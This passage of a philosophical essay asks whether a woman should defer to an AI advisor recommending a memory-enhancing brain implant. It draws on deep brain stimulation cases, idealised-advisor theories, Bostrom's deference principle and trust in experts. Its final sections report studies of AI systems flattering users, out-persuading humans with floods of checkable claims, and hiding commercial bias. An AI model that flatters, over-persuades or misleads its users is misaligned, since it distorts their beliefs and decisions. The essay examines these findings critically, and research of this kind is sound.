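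She should still look at the evidence she can examine safely. Reading how other musicians fared is unlikely to make her indifferent to music. The paradox would arise if the system offered her an hour-long simulation so accurate that she stopped caring about the cello during it, with no assurance that she would start caring again. If she could be sure of returning to her original values, she could try the simulation and then judge it by them.

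### Patients with a brain stimulator

Some patients with brain stimulators come fairly close to this, because doctors can switch the stimulator off. In 2004 Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man with Parkinson's disease who was manic while his stimulator was on. Switching it off ended the mania but left him severely disabled. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, when he could think clearly about both conditions. He chose stimulation, although it meant living in a psychiatric hospital.

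He made the choice when he was not manic, after experiencing both states. If he had made it while manic, we could suspect that the mania caused him to approve of being manic. Ana's later endorsement would be open to a similar suspicion, because she would give it after the change.

De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 patients in the Netherlands who had received stimulation for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) between 6 and 91 months earlier. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged as people, and one felt less herself. Some of those who felt more themselves still found particular changes alien, such as a sudden increase in sexual desire. One woman said it was as if the desire belonged to someone standing next to her, and it stopped when her therapist adjusted the settings.

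A patient whom the researchers call Adrian lost about 95% of his compulsions. His taste in music also changed, from mainly the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He believes he is now the man he would have been if he hadn't fallen ill at 13. His wife is glad about the compulsions, but finds him insensitive to other people and feels that "this is not the man I married". When doctors tried other settings, the compulsions came back. It is hard to say whether he or his wife is right, because she has known him for longer than he has known his new self, but may never have known him without OCD.

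Another patient, "Janet", can no longer concentrate on a book, has lost her creativity as a painter, and has become less interested in other people. She dislikes these changes, yet she thinks she is now closer to who she really is, because the illness had made her adapt to others too much. So whether someone approves of a change is a separate question from whether she recognises herself in it. Ana's system predicts that she will approve, but it makes no prediction about whether she would recognise herself.

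These interviews cannot show how common such changes are, because the researchers deliberately chose a varied group, partly on therapists' recommendations. The patients also received behavioural therapy, and many of the changes might follow from any recovery after decades of illness.

Researchers also dispute the wider evidence that deep brain stimulation changes personality. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) discusses a review by Gilbert and colleagues that found that only 12.5% of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link between stimulation and changes in personality or related features such as identity and autonomy. None of the relevant studies had a control group. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that much of the ethical debate may rest on speculation. Pugh and colleagues agree that the changes seem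 to be relatively rare, but doubt that better trials could always identify their cause. If a patient recovers and her personality changes when the stimulator is on, and both effects disappear when it is off, either the current or the recovery may have caused the personality change. To separate the two, researchers would need a comparison group who had recovered equally well without stimulation, which is hard to find because doctors mostly use stimulation when nothing else has worked.

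When assessing a patient's later approval, the cause of the change matters less than whether the change affects the patient's judgement. Even one well-documented case would show that a treatment can affect the judgement a patient uses to evaluate it, but it would not show that Ana's implant would do so.

### Which state should decide

Maslen and colleagues describe a hypothetical patient with anorexia who validly consents to stimulation. While it is on, she welcomes her new desires and asks to continue. When it is off, she is horrified by what happened to her and withdraws her consent. Her case makes it less attractive to conclude from the Dutch patient's case that the unstimulated state should always decide.

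Some researchers have argued that the supreme value patients like her place on thinness is itself pathological. On that view, what she says with the stimulator off reflects her illness, and doctors should listen to the patient who wants to get better. Maslen and colleagues note Jillian Craigie's objection that this begs the question, because the diagnosis already treats the value as a symptom. Dismissing a preference as adaptive also begs the question when it assumes that the person's life is worse.

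Maslen and colleagues recommend that doctors ask the patient to reflect both on and off stimulation, without automatically giving priority to her views in either state, and look at how stable her preferences are over time. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues observe that a patient on pills often decides whether to take the next one when the last has partly worn off, while a stimulator runs until someone turns it down. Unless doctors arrange otherwise, a patient with a stimulator therefore makes every decision about it under its influence.

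This advice rests on a view about what makes a change authentic, meaning true to the person who undergoes it. Some philosophers think authenticity means discovering a self that is already there, and others think it means choosing who to be. Pugh and colleagues combine the two in their 2017 article. They hold that the true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together, and that these tend to last because the person has reasons for them. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill hold instead that authenticity concerns the self here and now. They point out that continuing to have compulsions might fit the life story of someone with long-standing OCD, although her real self would be better off without them. Pugh and colleagues can accept this example, because a person may live with something for decades without valuing it. Ana's twenty years of playing the cello would not count for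 much if she had played only out of habit, but she has valued it throughout, and the rest of her life fits around it.

Philosophers also disagree about how to interpret such decisions. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, reports that Glannon discussed one patient's case in terms of autonomy, or self-government, and that Kraemer later interpreted the patient's decision in terms of authenticity. Richter finds such interpretations somewhat speculative, particularly because Kraemer's conclusions rest on one patient's testimony.

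Ana cannot follow the advice to reflect in both states, because she has not yet experienced life with the implant and could not turn it off afterwards. If some musicians had tested a version that doctors could turn off, their experience would be the best substitute. The system could report what they chose once they wanted to play again and could still remember not wanting to. There would be less reason to suspect that the implant had caused their choice, though even a temporary change might have lasting effects. If most of them asked to have it turned back on, Ana would have a better reason to accept than the gladness of recipients whose implants had stayed on.

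## What a better-informed version of you would want

When Ana says she doesn't want to become a woman with no interest in music, the system might answer, "If you understood what I understand, you would choose the implant." This is a stronger claim than the prediction that she will be glad afterward, because it is about Ana with the values she has now rather than the values she would have after the operation. It implies that only ignorance or poor reasoning keeps her from agreeing.

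Philosophers use the term "idealised self" for the person someone would be with full information and faultless reasoning. If Ana's idealised self would want her to have the implant, her refusal starts to look like a mistake by her own standards.

An AI advisor that favors the implant can easily conclude that a better-informed Ana would want it, on the mistaken assumption that anyone with the same information would agree. But two oncologists with the same cancer and training may choose different treatments for themselves. To say what an informed Ana would want, the system has to start with what she cares about and work out how that would change as she learned more.

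### The idealised self as an advisor

Peter Railton argued in the 1980s that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he had full and vivid information about his situation and made no errors of reasoning, rather than simply what he wants now. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

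Michael Smith later used an example to explain why it matters that the idealised self wants something *for* the actual person. A squash player has just lost badly and is so angry that if he goes over to shake hands, he will hit his opponent with the racket. A perfectly rational version of him would feel no such urge and would shake hands. If the player copied that version, he would walk over and hit his opponent. But that version would advise him to leave the court, because it would take his temper into account.

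Ana should likewise ask her idealised self for advice rather than follow her example. Her idealised self already remembers everything and reasons perfectly, so she has no use for an implant that improves memory and reasoning. If Ana copied her, Ana would decline the implant for a reason that doesn't apply to her. She should instead ask what her idealised self would want for a woman who forgets names, struggles with her pension statements and loves the cello.

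Theories of this kind are attractive because they let us say Ana is wrong about her own good without judging her by somebody else's values. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the ends by which we judge how well a person's life has gone should not be completely alien to her own. Railton shared this intuition, and found it hard to see how something could be part of a person's good if it could never appeal to her, however rational and well informed she became.

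### Extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) developed a related idea for a different purpose, to specify what a very powerful AI system should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

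On this proposal, the volition of humankind is what people would wish if they knew more, had more time to think, were more like the people they want to be, and had developed together. The AI system would act on these wishes only where it could predict them and they mostly agreed. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the idea, nearly everyone might turn out to object to an AI turning them into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings.

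Ana needs an extrapolation for only one person, but one person's wishes can also diverge. Yudkowsky proposed three rough measures of this problem. *Spread* is high when nobody can predict what she would end up wanting. *Muddle* is high when her wishes contradict each other, as with someone who would reject a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation; at a medium distance, she would need a long education first; and at a long distance, the wish would make no sense to her.

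Suppose Ana refuses the implant because she thinks one patient in twenty gets a serious infection, when the true figure is one in two thousand. The system can tell her so, and she may change her mind on the spot. This gives her a partial test of its claim that a better-informed version of her would want the implant. If she still refuses after hearing everything the system can put into words, either the claim is false or it depends on extrapolating to a version of her who differs from her in more than that information.

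Yudkowsky thought that people should go only a short way beyond someone's stated wishes when guessing what that person would want if better informed. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, because people are bad at making these guesses and too ready to interfere for each other's own good. He didn't apply this rule to machines. In his view, a genie that warns Fred that his wish would kill him, then grants it on Fred's orders, has not helped him.

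But even for a machine, he wanted an extrapolated wish to count for less the more distant the future self was from us, and to lose weight faster if the wish was "do this" than if it was "don't". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably advanced future selves would value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. Ana has received an unexplained recommendation to have the operation, and by this rule she should take it less seriously than she would an unexplained warning against it.

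Yudkowsky also discussed wishes that a person would disown if he changed. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but also hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. With less hatred, he would be horrified at having wanted Steve dead, so the killing is not part of his volition. Yudkowsky suspected that if people modified themselves routinely, we would treat this regret much like Fred's regret on learning that the diamond was in box B. After the operation, Ana would also disown her wish to keep playing, so the system might say her case is similar. But unlike Fred, she doesn't already want to lose the feeling behind her wish, her love of music.

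### Comparing two lives from the inside

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) concludes that such accounts are unworkable. Connie Rosati, who called them "Ideal Advisor" theories, published a similar critique in 1995. Both doubted that a single mind could hold and compare all the lives a person might lead.

Ana's idealised self could learn about life with the implant from descriptions. She would keep Ana's love of music, but if L. A. Paul is right about new experiences, she would not learn what that life is like. She could instead live that life, but part of what it is like is not missing the cello. If she still longed to play, she would feel a deprivation that the real recipient never feels. If she didn't, she would understand the life but would no longer judge it by Ana's values.

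Sobel considered a way round this, in which the idealised self lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and finally recovers all her memories and ranks the lives. He saw no good reason to think that someone in this state could rank them reliably. She would remember both loving the quartet and finding it a waste of time, and would have to look back on both from some third outlook. Rosati objects that any such outlook depends on a particular temperament, sensitivities and concerns, and that no one set of these lets a person appreciate every life she could lead. Someone with none of them would have no point of view and would not be Ana.

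This objection is most damaging to a theory that *defines* Ana's good as the choice of someone who has compared everything. An advisor only has to compare two lives, and people can often do that without living them. For example, nobody has to try both to know that a day spent with a good book is better than a day spent running from wild animals. Even if the idealised self's wishes don't define Ana's good, they can be evidence of it, and incomplete evidence can still be useful.

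The reply works well for the artificial hand, because Ana can imagine a stronger grip, and her idealised self could learn about the hand while keeping all the concerns by which she would judge it. The reply is weaker for the brain implant, because fully appreciating one life seems to require losing the ability to appreciate the other.

### The order of learning

Even if a mind could take in all the facts, what it ends up wanting might depend on which facts it learned first. Imagine that the system simulates two versions of Ana. One spends a year studying the great cello recordings and then reads about what implant recipients have achieved. The other reads about the recipients first and is halfway through a mathematics degree by the time she reaches the recordings. Both end up with the same information, but they may still want different things, just as two students can leave the same university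 with different passions because of the course each took first.

One proposal is to simulate many versions of a person, taken from different times in her life and developed along different paths, and let them bargain and vote. Suppose that six of ten simulated Anas recommend the implant. That 60% is the share of these simulations in favor, not the probability that the implant is good for her. If the system adds five more Anas from the year when she joined the quartet, and all five reject the implant, the vote becomes six for and nine against, even though nothing about the implant has changed. The system still needs a reason to include one set of Anas and not the other.

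The problem may get worse as the simulated Anas develop further. *CEV*, an online critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, argues that agreement gets harder to reach the more we extrapolate. People differ much more in their abstract ideals than in what they want in concrete, immediate situations, and extrapolation gives those ideals a large role. The critique suggests finding the common ground first and extrapolating from there. For Ana, this would mean settling conflicts among the things she wants now, such as having time to practise and keeping up at work, before asking what a wiser Ana would want. She would more easily recognise her own wishes in the resulting advice, but it would be less likely to reveal a deep mistake.

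### When the idealised self looks down on the actual one

Sobel also asked how an idealised self would regard the person she is advising. Ana's idealised self has a perfect memory and follows any argument at once. She might see an ordinary life the way we see life after a severe brain injury. Some people say they would rather die than live with such an injury. If the idealised self felt the same about being Ana, she might want Ana to die, even though Ana enjoys her life.

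Perhaps this reaction mostly expresses horror at the *loss*. People tend to feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, so someone who imagines sinking to Ana's level will rate her life lower than someone who compares the two conditions without treating either as their own. Railton's formula also helps here, because it is about what the idealised self would want if she were to find herself in Ana's actual condition. Someone who expects to wake up as Ana tomorrow has good reason to want Ana's evenings to go well.

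The theory was meant to explain what "best for Ana" means, so it would be circular to remove the problem by stipulating that the idealised self wants only what is best for her.

Some of the difficulty remains even if the idealised self is kind. She is more like Ana with the implant than Ana without it, because the implant would make Ana better at remembering and reasoning. A mind with enormous intellectual powers may value them highly because it has so much use for them. It might see the implant as a small step towards thinking clearly, and hardly notice the quartet. Ana would be getting advice from someone who favours this kind of enhancement, and she could fairly ask whether that preference comes from knowing more or from being cleverer. The artificial hand doesn't raise this worry, because full information does not bias anyone towards artificial hands.

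### Choosing among idealised selves

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has been sympathetic to these theories, argues that they leave a person with many idealised selves and no neutral way to choose among them. He imagines a version of himself who has a brain the size of a galaxy and wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. This being cannot explain why, except by hesitantly comparing the patterns to happiness and abstract jazz, and it warns him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith asks whether this being has seen something precious or has gone wrong.

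Carlsmith points out that facts don't tell a person how to settle a conflict between things she wants for their own sake. Ana wants both a sharper mind and a musical life. Even if she knew every fact about both, she would still have to decide how much each matters. So we can't identify the right idealised self just by saying that it has full information.

Perhaps Ana's own attitudes could determine which process of reflection is right. If she trusts calm thought and long talks with friends, her idealised self is the person she would become through them. But she may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the implant. She could also trust the wrong process, since some people would happily choose one that shut out every unwelcome argument.

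The reply that they wouldn't choose such a process if they were better informed brings back the question of which better-informed self to consult. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. It also isn't enough for a process to produce someone who approves of it, since brainwashing can do that, and so can the device, described in the discussion of later endorsement, that makes its owner glad to have it.

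Carlsmith concludes that it's best to think of hypothetical selves as candidate advisors. Ana may be wise to listen to them, but she doesn't have to obey them. When a friend was distressed that his idealised self might turn out to be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could refuse to follow that self. At some point a person has to decide what to stand for, and Carlsmith thinks this is partly creation and not only discovery. He admits that he hasn't fully worked out how such a choice differs from an arbitrary one.

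Many of the possible selves may still agree. If every remotely plausible idealised Ana would reject an implant that caused constant pain, Ana would be making a mistake by getting it, whichever of them was the "true" one. Carlsmith accepts this, and suggests that a good deal of vagueness may be tolerable. So the system's claim is strongest if it holds for nearly every reasonable way of informing Ana. She should ask whether the system has tried several ways, and what the dissenting versions of her said.

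A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that betting on agreement among one's idealised selves has no downside only for people whose values are still unformed. The case for the bet is that Ana gains by following her idealised selves if they agree and loses nothing if they don't, because then no answer is better than another. In the milder version of the story, Ana doesn't know how much the music should count, so she loses little by letting a process fill in the answer. In the main version she already knows what she cares about, so if she gives up the cello to follow a more or less arbitrary process, she loses something by the only standard she has.

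### Realism, subjectivism and constructivism

How much an advisor could know about what is good for Ana depends on what makes something good for her. This is a question for metaethics, the study of what values are and what, if anything, makes claims about them true.

Realists about a person's good hold that it is at least partly independent of her attitudes. If understanding the world is good for people whether or not they care about it, then Ana's most basic values could be mistaken. She could be fully informed about both lives, reason without error, prefer the cello, and still be wrong. On this view, an idealised Ana's wishes are at best good evidence that the implant is good, as a healthy person's eyesight is good evidence of the colour of a wall. Her wishes don't make it good, so if two idealised Anas disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

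If realism is true, an AI system could discover facts about value that Ana has missed, but those facts wouldn't necessarily favour the implant. Most realist lists of what is good for people also include friendship and the appreciation of beauty, and the system might find that Ana underrates her evenings with the quartet. The system would also need some way to learn about these values, and a better memory for surgical outcomes wouldn't help.

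On subjectivist views, what is good for Ana ultimately depends on what she wants or values, perhaps after some correction. The system then can't discover that she cares about the wrong things. It can only know better than she does what follows from what she cares about, though it may know this much better. Suppose Ana believes she plays for love of the music. From years of conversations, the system notices that she practises eagerly before rehearsals and hardly touches the cello when the quartet is away. She may really be attached to the other three players and their weekly rehearsals. If she would keep these with the implant, learning this might change her mind without anyone correcting her deepest values.

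Constructivist views fall between the two. They hold that truths about what to value arise from valuing itself, and that a person can get them wrong. On Sharon Street's version, a value is mistaken if it doesn't survive scrutiny in light of the person's other values. The system could show Ana that her devotion to the cello conflicts with most of her other commitments, or that it supports them. But two people who start from different values may end with different truths, so the system can't assume that a conclusion about someone else applies to Ana. Constructivists in the tradition of Kant think that some values follow from being a person who values anything at all. If the ability to reason is one of these, Ana has some reason to protect it whatever her tastes. The claim that she must increase it, even if that means losing what she loves, would need further argument.

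Constructivists can also disagree about who has to do the scrutinising. If it is enough that a value *would* survive scrutiny, a system could run the test and report the result. If the truth depends on Ana actually carrying out the scrutiny, the system can supply arguments and point out inconsistencies, but it can't complete the process for her.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should follow a wise enough advisor whether or not there are objective values. The essay is about handing society's most important decisions to AI systems, but one of its arguments applies to Ana. If you would refuse a drink on learning that it was poisoned, you have a reason to refuse it now. Similarly, if you know that further reflection would lead you to pursue some aim, you already have a reason to pursue it. If there are objective values, they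 are roughly what your idealised self would care about, so you should revise your aims to match. If there are none, the AI systems would work out an improved compromise among human values, so there would be no alien truths to fear.

The poison example makes the argument look easier than it is, because the drinker already wants to stay alive and is wrong only about what is in the glass. Carlsmith suspects that theories of idealised values get much of their appeal from cases like this, where better information helps someone get what she already wants. Ana may have no such mistake for the system to correct. The argument also works only if we know which way of reflecting to trust, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an arbitrary process could have disastrous results. He proposes testing the systems' philosophical ability first and then asking them whether objective values exist.

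Ana could ask too, but the answer would probably be controversial. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in 2009, 56.4% favoured moral realism and 27.7% favoured anti-realism. That question was about morality, and what is good for one person is no easier to settle.

Ana's uncertainty about realism can affect her decision. Suppose she thinks the system has a 0.8 probability of being right about the implant if realism is true, but only 0.3 if her good depends on her attitudes, because she has heard its reasons and still cares about the cello. If she gives each view a probability of 0.5, her overall probability that the system is right is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. If she gives realism a probability of only 0.2, the overall probability falls to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. So she could accept everything the system says about the surgery and her future moods,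 and her verdict on the implant could still depend on a dispute in metaethics.

### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, a general rule he calls the principle of epistemic deference. By superintelligence he means a mind that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field. He reasons that such a mind would have a better vantage point than ours, and that its beliefs on most topics would probably be more likely than ours to be true.

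Bostrom introduced the principle to deal with a problem in designing AI. People disagree about ethics and have often been badly wrong, so anyone who wrote today's moral opinions into a superintelligence would risk making today's errors permanent. It might be safer to give the system an indirect goal and let it work out what that goal requires. His main example is extrapolated volition, in which the system does what we would want after better reflection. The principle is general enough to seem to cover patients considering an operation, though it was not written for them.

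The argument for the principle is hard to reject if its condition holds. Someone who knows that another mind is more likely to be right about a question, and that it has considered her own evidence, would need a special reason to prefer her own answer. But the argument depends heavily on that condition. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, a short encyclopedia entry, leaves out the words "probably" and "on most topics", which makes the rule look much broader than it is. A mind could be right more often than Ana on nearly every subject and still do worse on the one she is asking about.

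In a note, Bostrom allows an exception for topics on which we have good reason to think our own beliefs are more accurate. For example, a person might know better than the system what she is thinking at a given moment if it can't scan her brain. He adds that the exception may be unnecessary if the superintelligence has access to our opinions, because we could then let it judge when to trust them. This is reasonable for opinions that Ana can report, but it works less well for what she knows about playing the cello but can't put into words, unless the system can read that from her brain.

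The principle is also about beliefs, whereas Ana has to make a choice. It covers that choice completely only if there is a fact about which life is better for her and the system is better placed to know it. On a realist view, there may well be such a fact. On a subjectivist view, there are facts about what follows from her concerns, and she should defer to a superintelligence about those. But if her idealised selves disagree and none of them is authoritative, the system has nothing further to be right about. A truthful superintelligence would then report the disagreement. If the system instead told Ana that she "would choose this", she would have some reason to doubt that it was as well placed to know as it claimed.

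Bostrom considered this possibility for an AI system with the goal of doing what is morally right. He suggested that if the system assigned a high enough probability to there being no suitable moral truths, it could fall back on extrapolated volition or shut itself down. Similarly, if Ana's advisor found no fact about which life was better for her, it could tell her so, describe what each choice would bring, and make no recommendation.

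Seeming to understand more than Ana does also doesn't make her system a superintelligence. Under Bostrom's principle, she should defer to a mind that actually has the better vantage point, but the principle doesn't include a way to recognise one, so a confident system with a mediocre grasp of what is good for her could quote it to her too.

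## Can a person tell whether an AI advisor deserves trust?

Even if an AI system knows better than Ana which life would suit her, she can reasonably defer to it only if she can tell that it does. Premise 3 of the argument for deferring is that she can recognise the system as competent and honest. Recognising this is difficult because she consulted the system about things she doesn't know.

### Goldman's novice

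In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks the same question about modern laypeople. His "novice" hears two experts contradict each other and has no opinions on the subject that she trusts enough to help her choose between them. She therefore can't judge the experts the way a scientist can judge a colleague, by comparing their claims with what she already believes.

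Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept whatever someone presents to her as true, as long as she understands it and has no stronger reason not to. Goldman replies that facts about the speaker can still make an enormous difference. If you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the passing traffic, you can believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. Burge's principle also doesn't help you choose between two speakers who contradict each other.

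Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Ana can similarly ask whether the system has records of musicians who got the implant, and whether anyone followed them for more than a few months. If not, the system is in much the same position as the man in the blindfold, however fluently it describes their lives.

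Ana is a novice about neurosurgery, but she knows what the cello means to her. On that subject she is more like the scientist judging a colleague, and she can trust the system less if what it says about her seems wrong.

Goldman identifies five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge experts: their arguments, agreement from other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. A common worry is that using such lists well takes expertise. Each kind of evidence also has its own problems when the advisor is an AI.

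### Being convinced

Ana cannot check most of what the system tells her about the brain, so she may judge its arguments by whether they convince her. This would be a reasonable test if false conclusions were much harder to argue for than true ones, but they may not be for a skilled persuader.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did. They also beat 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. Across the studies, 48% of the people who initially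 opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information they give. A debater took about 90 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited a system to short replies at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

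Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had the same AI model argue for both sides of six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then learns that he could get $300 online. Some of the 189 participants read short passages advising the generous choice, and others read passages advising the selfish one. Those who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a philosopher with a PhD made no significant difference.

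In another of their experiments, 663 people judged a dilemma before and after an AI system recommended the selfish option. The recommendation came with good reasons, with a restatement of the problem instead of reasons, or with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200. Good reasons were no more persuasive than the restatement. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points away from the selfish option, though the researchers had not predicted this and advise caution about it. They conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it.

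More claims made the AI more persuasive in one set of experiments, but reasons added nothing in the other. The topics may explain the difference. A conversation about public policy can bring up dozens of facts that a participant has never heard, while anyone can easily see what is at stake between a nephew and his uncle. The implant is more like the policy questions, because Ana knows little about it.

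In either case, her conviction is weak evidence. If the system could have convinced her of the opposite almost as easily, her conviction mostly reflects its skill. She can still learn from its arguments. If it tells her that one patient in two thousand gets a serious infection, she can look that up, and the figure is then evidence no matter how persuasive the system is.

### Agreement among systems

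Ana could ask four more AI systems about the implant, and all of them might recommend it. Whether their agreement should persuade her depends on how their errors are related.

A recommendation from the system that recommends 80% of good changes and 50% of bad ones raised her probability from 0.3 to 0.41. If a second system with the same error rates, but whose mistakes are independent of the first's, also recommends the implant, her probability rises to 0.52. A third such system would bring it to 0.64. But if the other systems always repeat the first one's recommendation, her probability stays at 0.41 however many she asks.

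Goldman uses a similar point to argue that a novice shouldn't simply count experts. If she knows that several people's opinions depend entirely on one another, he thinks she should let only one of them sway her. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but denies that Goldman's principle always holds. A second opinion that depends on the first can be worth something if the second advisor is more likely to agree when the first is right than when it is wrong, though it may not be worth much. If the second system endorses 96% of the first one's good recommendations and 90% of its bad ones, its agreement raises Ana's probability only from 0.41 to 0.42.

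AI systems from different companies are unlikely to give independent advice, because their makers train them on much of the same text and reward them for answers that people like. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, reports a comparison in which several models were all more inclined to flatter and agree with the user than crowdsourced human advisors were. This suggests that the models share at least one fault that matters in an advisor, though it doesn't show that they share errors about implants. If Ana asks the same model again in a new conversation, she learns whether it is consistent, but it could be consistently wrong.

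A person may learn more from two similarly trained AI systems when they disagree than when they agree. If they reach opposite verdicts, at least one of them is wrong, and the person may be able to see from their reasons which assumption the decision depends on.

### Credentials and interests

A patient who can't assess a surgeon's skill can ask whether the surgeon has a licence. She is then relying on what Goldman calls "meta-expertise", or expertise about who is an expert. For an AI system, the nearest equivalents to a licence are scores on standard tests and any regulatory approval. These could be good evidence about its medical knowledge, but not about which life would be better for Ana, since she can't check that independently. Landes and colleagues cite a study in which people rated an AI system's moral advice as more moral and thoughtful than an expert's. If the raters were novices,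 their approval doesn't help another novice tell whether to trust the advice.

The interests behind AI advice can be hard to see. A surgeon who owns shares in an implant company could declare that conflict of interest. With an AI system, the interest may lie with the company that makes it, which might sell implants, receive a fee for each referral, or hope to sell the data that implants produce. Elon Musk, for example, founded both Neuralink and xAI, which makes a chatbot. Someone who asks the chatbot about an implant should know about this connection, though it is no evidence that the chatbot favours implants.

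Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build persuasive AI could decide which positions their models will argue for. Such a preference could enter through training or through instructions that users never see. Asking the system whether it has a commercial bias might not help, since it could give a false answer without any intent to deceive. Ana can learn more by finding out who would earn money if she said yes and whether the system ever advises people against its maker's products.

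### Advisors that agree too easily

Companies also want users to like their products, and people tend to like advisors who agree with them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked participants how they would split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with an AI system, some with another participant, and others decided alone. The AI system affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisors. It never openly challenged anyone, and the human advisors did so 3% of the time.

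When the researchers asked the AI system directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. Its advice apparently depended a good deal on who it was talking to. Participants still rated it as more rational and trustworthy than the human advisors, and the more an advisor agreed with them, the less manipulative they thought it was. Ana's sense that her advisor isn't manipulating her may therefore be unreliable.

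*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar problems in 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude from one week of December 2025. It used another AI model to find conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments, or lead her to hand over decisions that depend on her values. The most common severe risk, distorted belief, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with these risks received a thumbs-up more often than average.

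Two of the 2026 paper's four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the report that Claude can mislead people comes partly from its own developer. The paper reports that Claude does this more often by confirming people's beliefs or overstating its certainty than by inventing falsehoods.

Ana's system recommends something she doesn't want, which counts slightly in its favour because it isn't flattering her in the obvious way. But an advisor can also please people by appealing to their values while recommending something they don't want. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisors responding to eight everyday dilemmas. A questionnaire about each participant's values determined what the advisors recommended. When asked which advisor they would consult, participants chose the one that used their own values to argue for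 the opposite decision 40% of the time, the one that shared both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time.

Perhaps they wanted to hear the other side from someone who understood them. That seems sensible, but it also means that a system could make the implant more appealing to Ana by telling her that a better memory would let her learn every Bach suite by heart, even though it predicts that she won't want to play them.

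### Track records and shaped preferences

A track record should be the most useful of Goldman's five kinds of evidence, because Ana can check it without understanding how the system works. But people may not use it. In the remaining experiment by Landes and colleagues, 490 people tried an AI system that the researchers had secretly set up to give either good or useless advice. When one participant asked about teammates who weren't doing their share of the work, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated this version far lower. Yet when both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma, the quality of the earlier advice had no detectable effect on how far participants changed their minds.

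There is some sense in this, since advice can contain a good point whoever gives it. But together with the finding that good reasons added nothing, it suggests that the participants relied on neither the advisor's record nor its reasons. Ana has used her system for years, while the participants had only a few exchanges with their advisor, so she may take its record more seriously than they did.

She should also consider which of its successes count as evidence that she can trust it. Suppose she finds fifty of its old predictions, and 45 came true. Thirty were about how she would like something the system had recommended, and 29 of these were right. The other twenty were about matters it couldn't influence, such as how long a builder would take, and 16 of these were right. The system was right 90% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time on matters it couldn't influence. None of the fifty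 predictions concerned a permanent change to her mind.

The thirty predictions about her own tastes are hard to interpret because the system may have helped make them true, just as the streaming service gets people to enjoy what it recommends. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a company trains its system on users' approval, and some kinds of conversation make users both more dependent and more approving, the training can favour those conversations.

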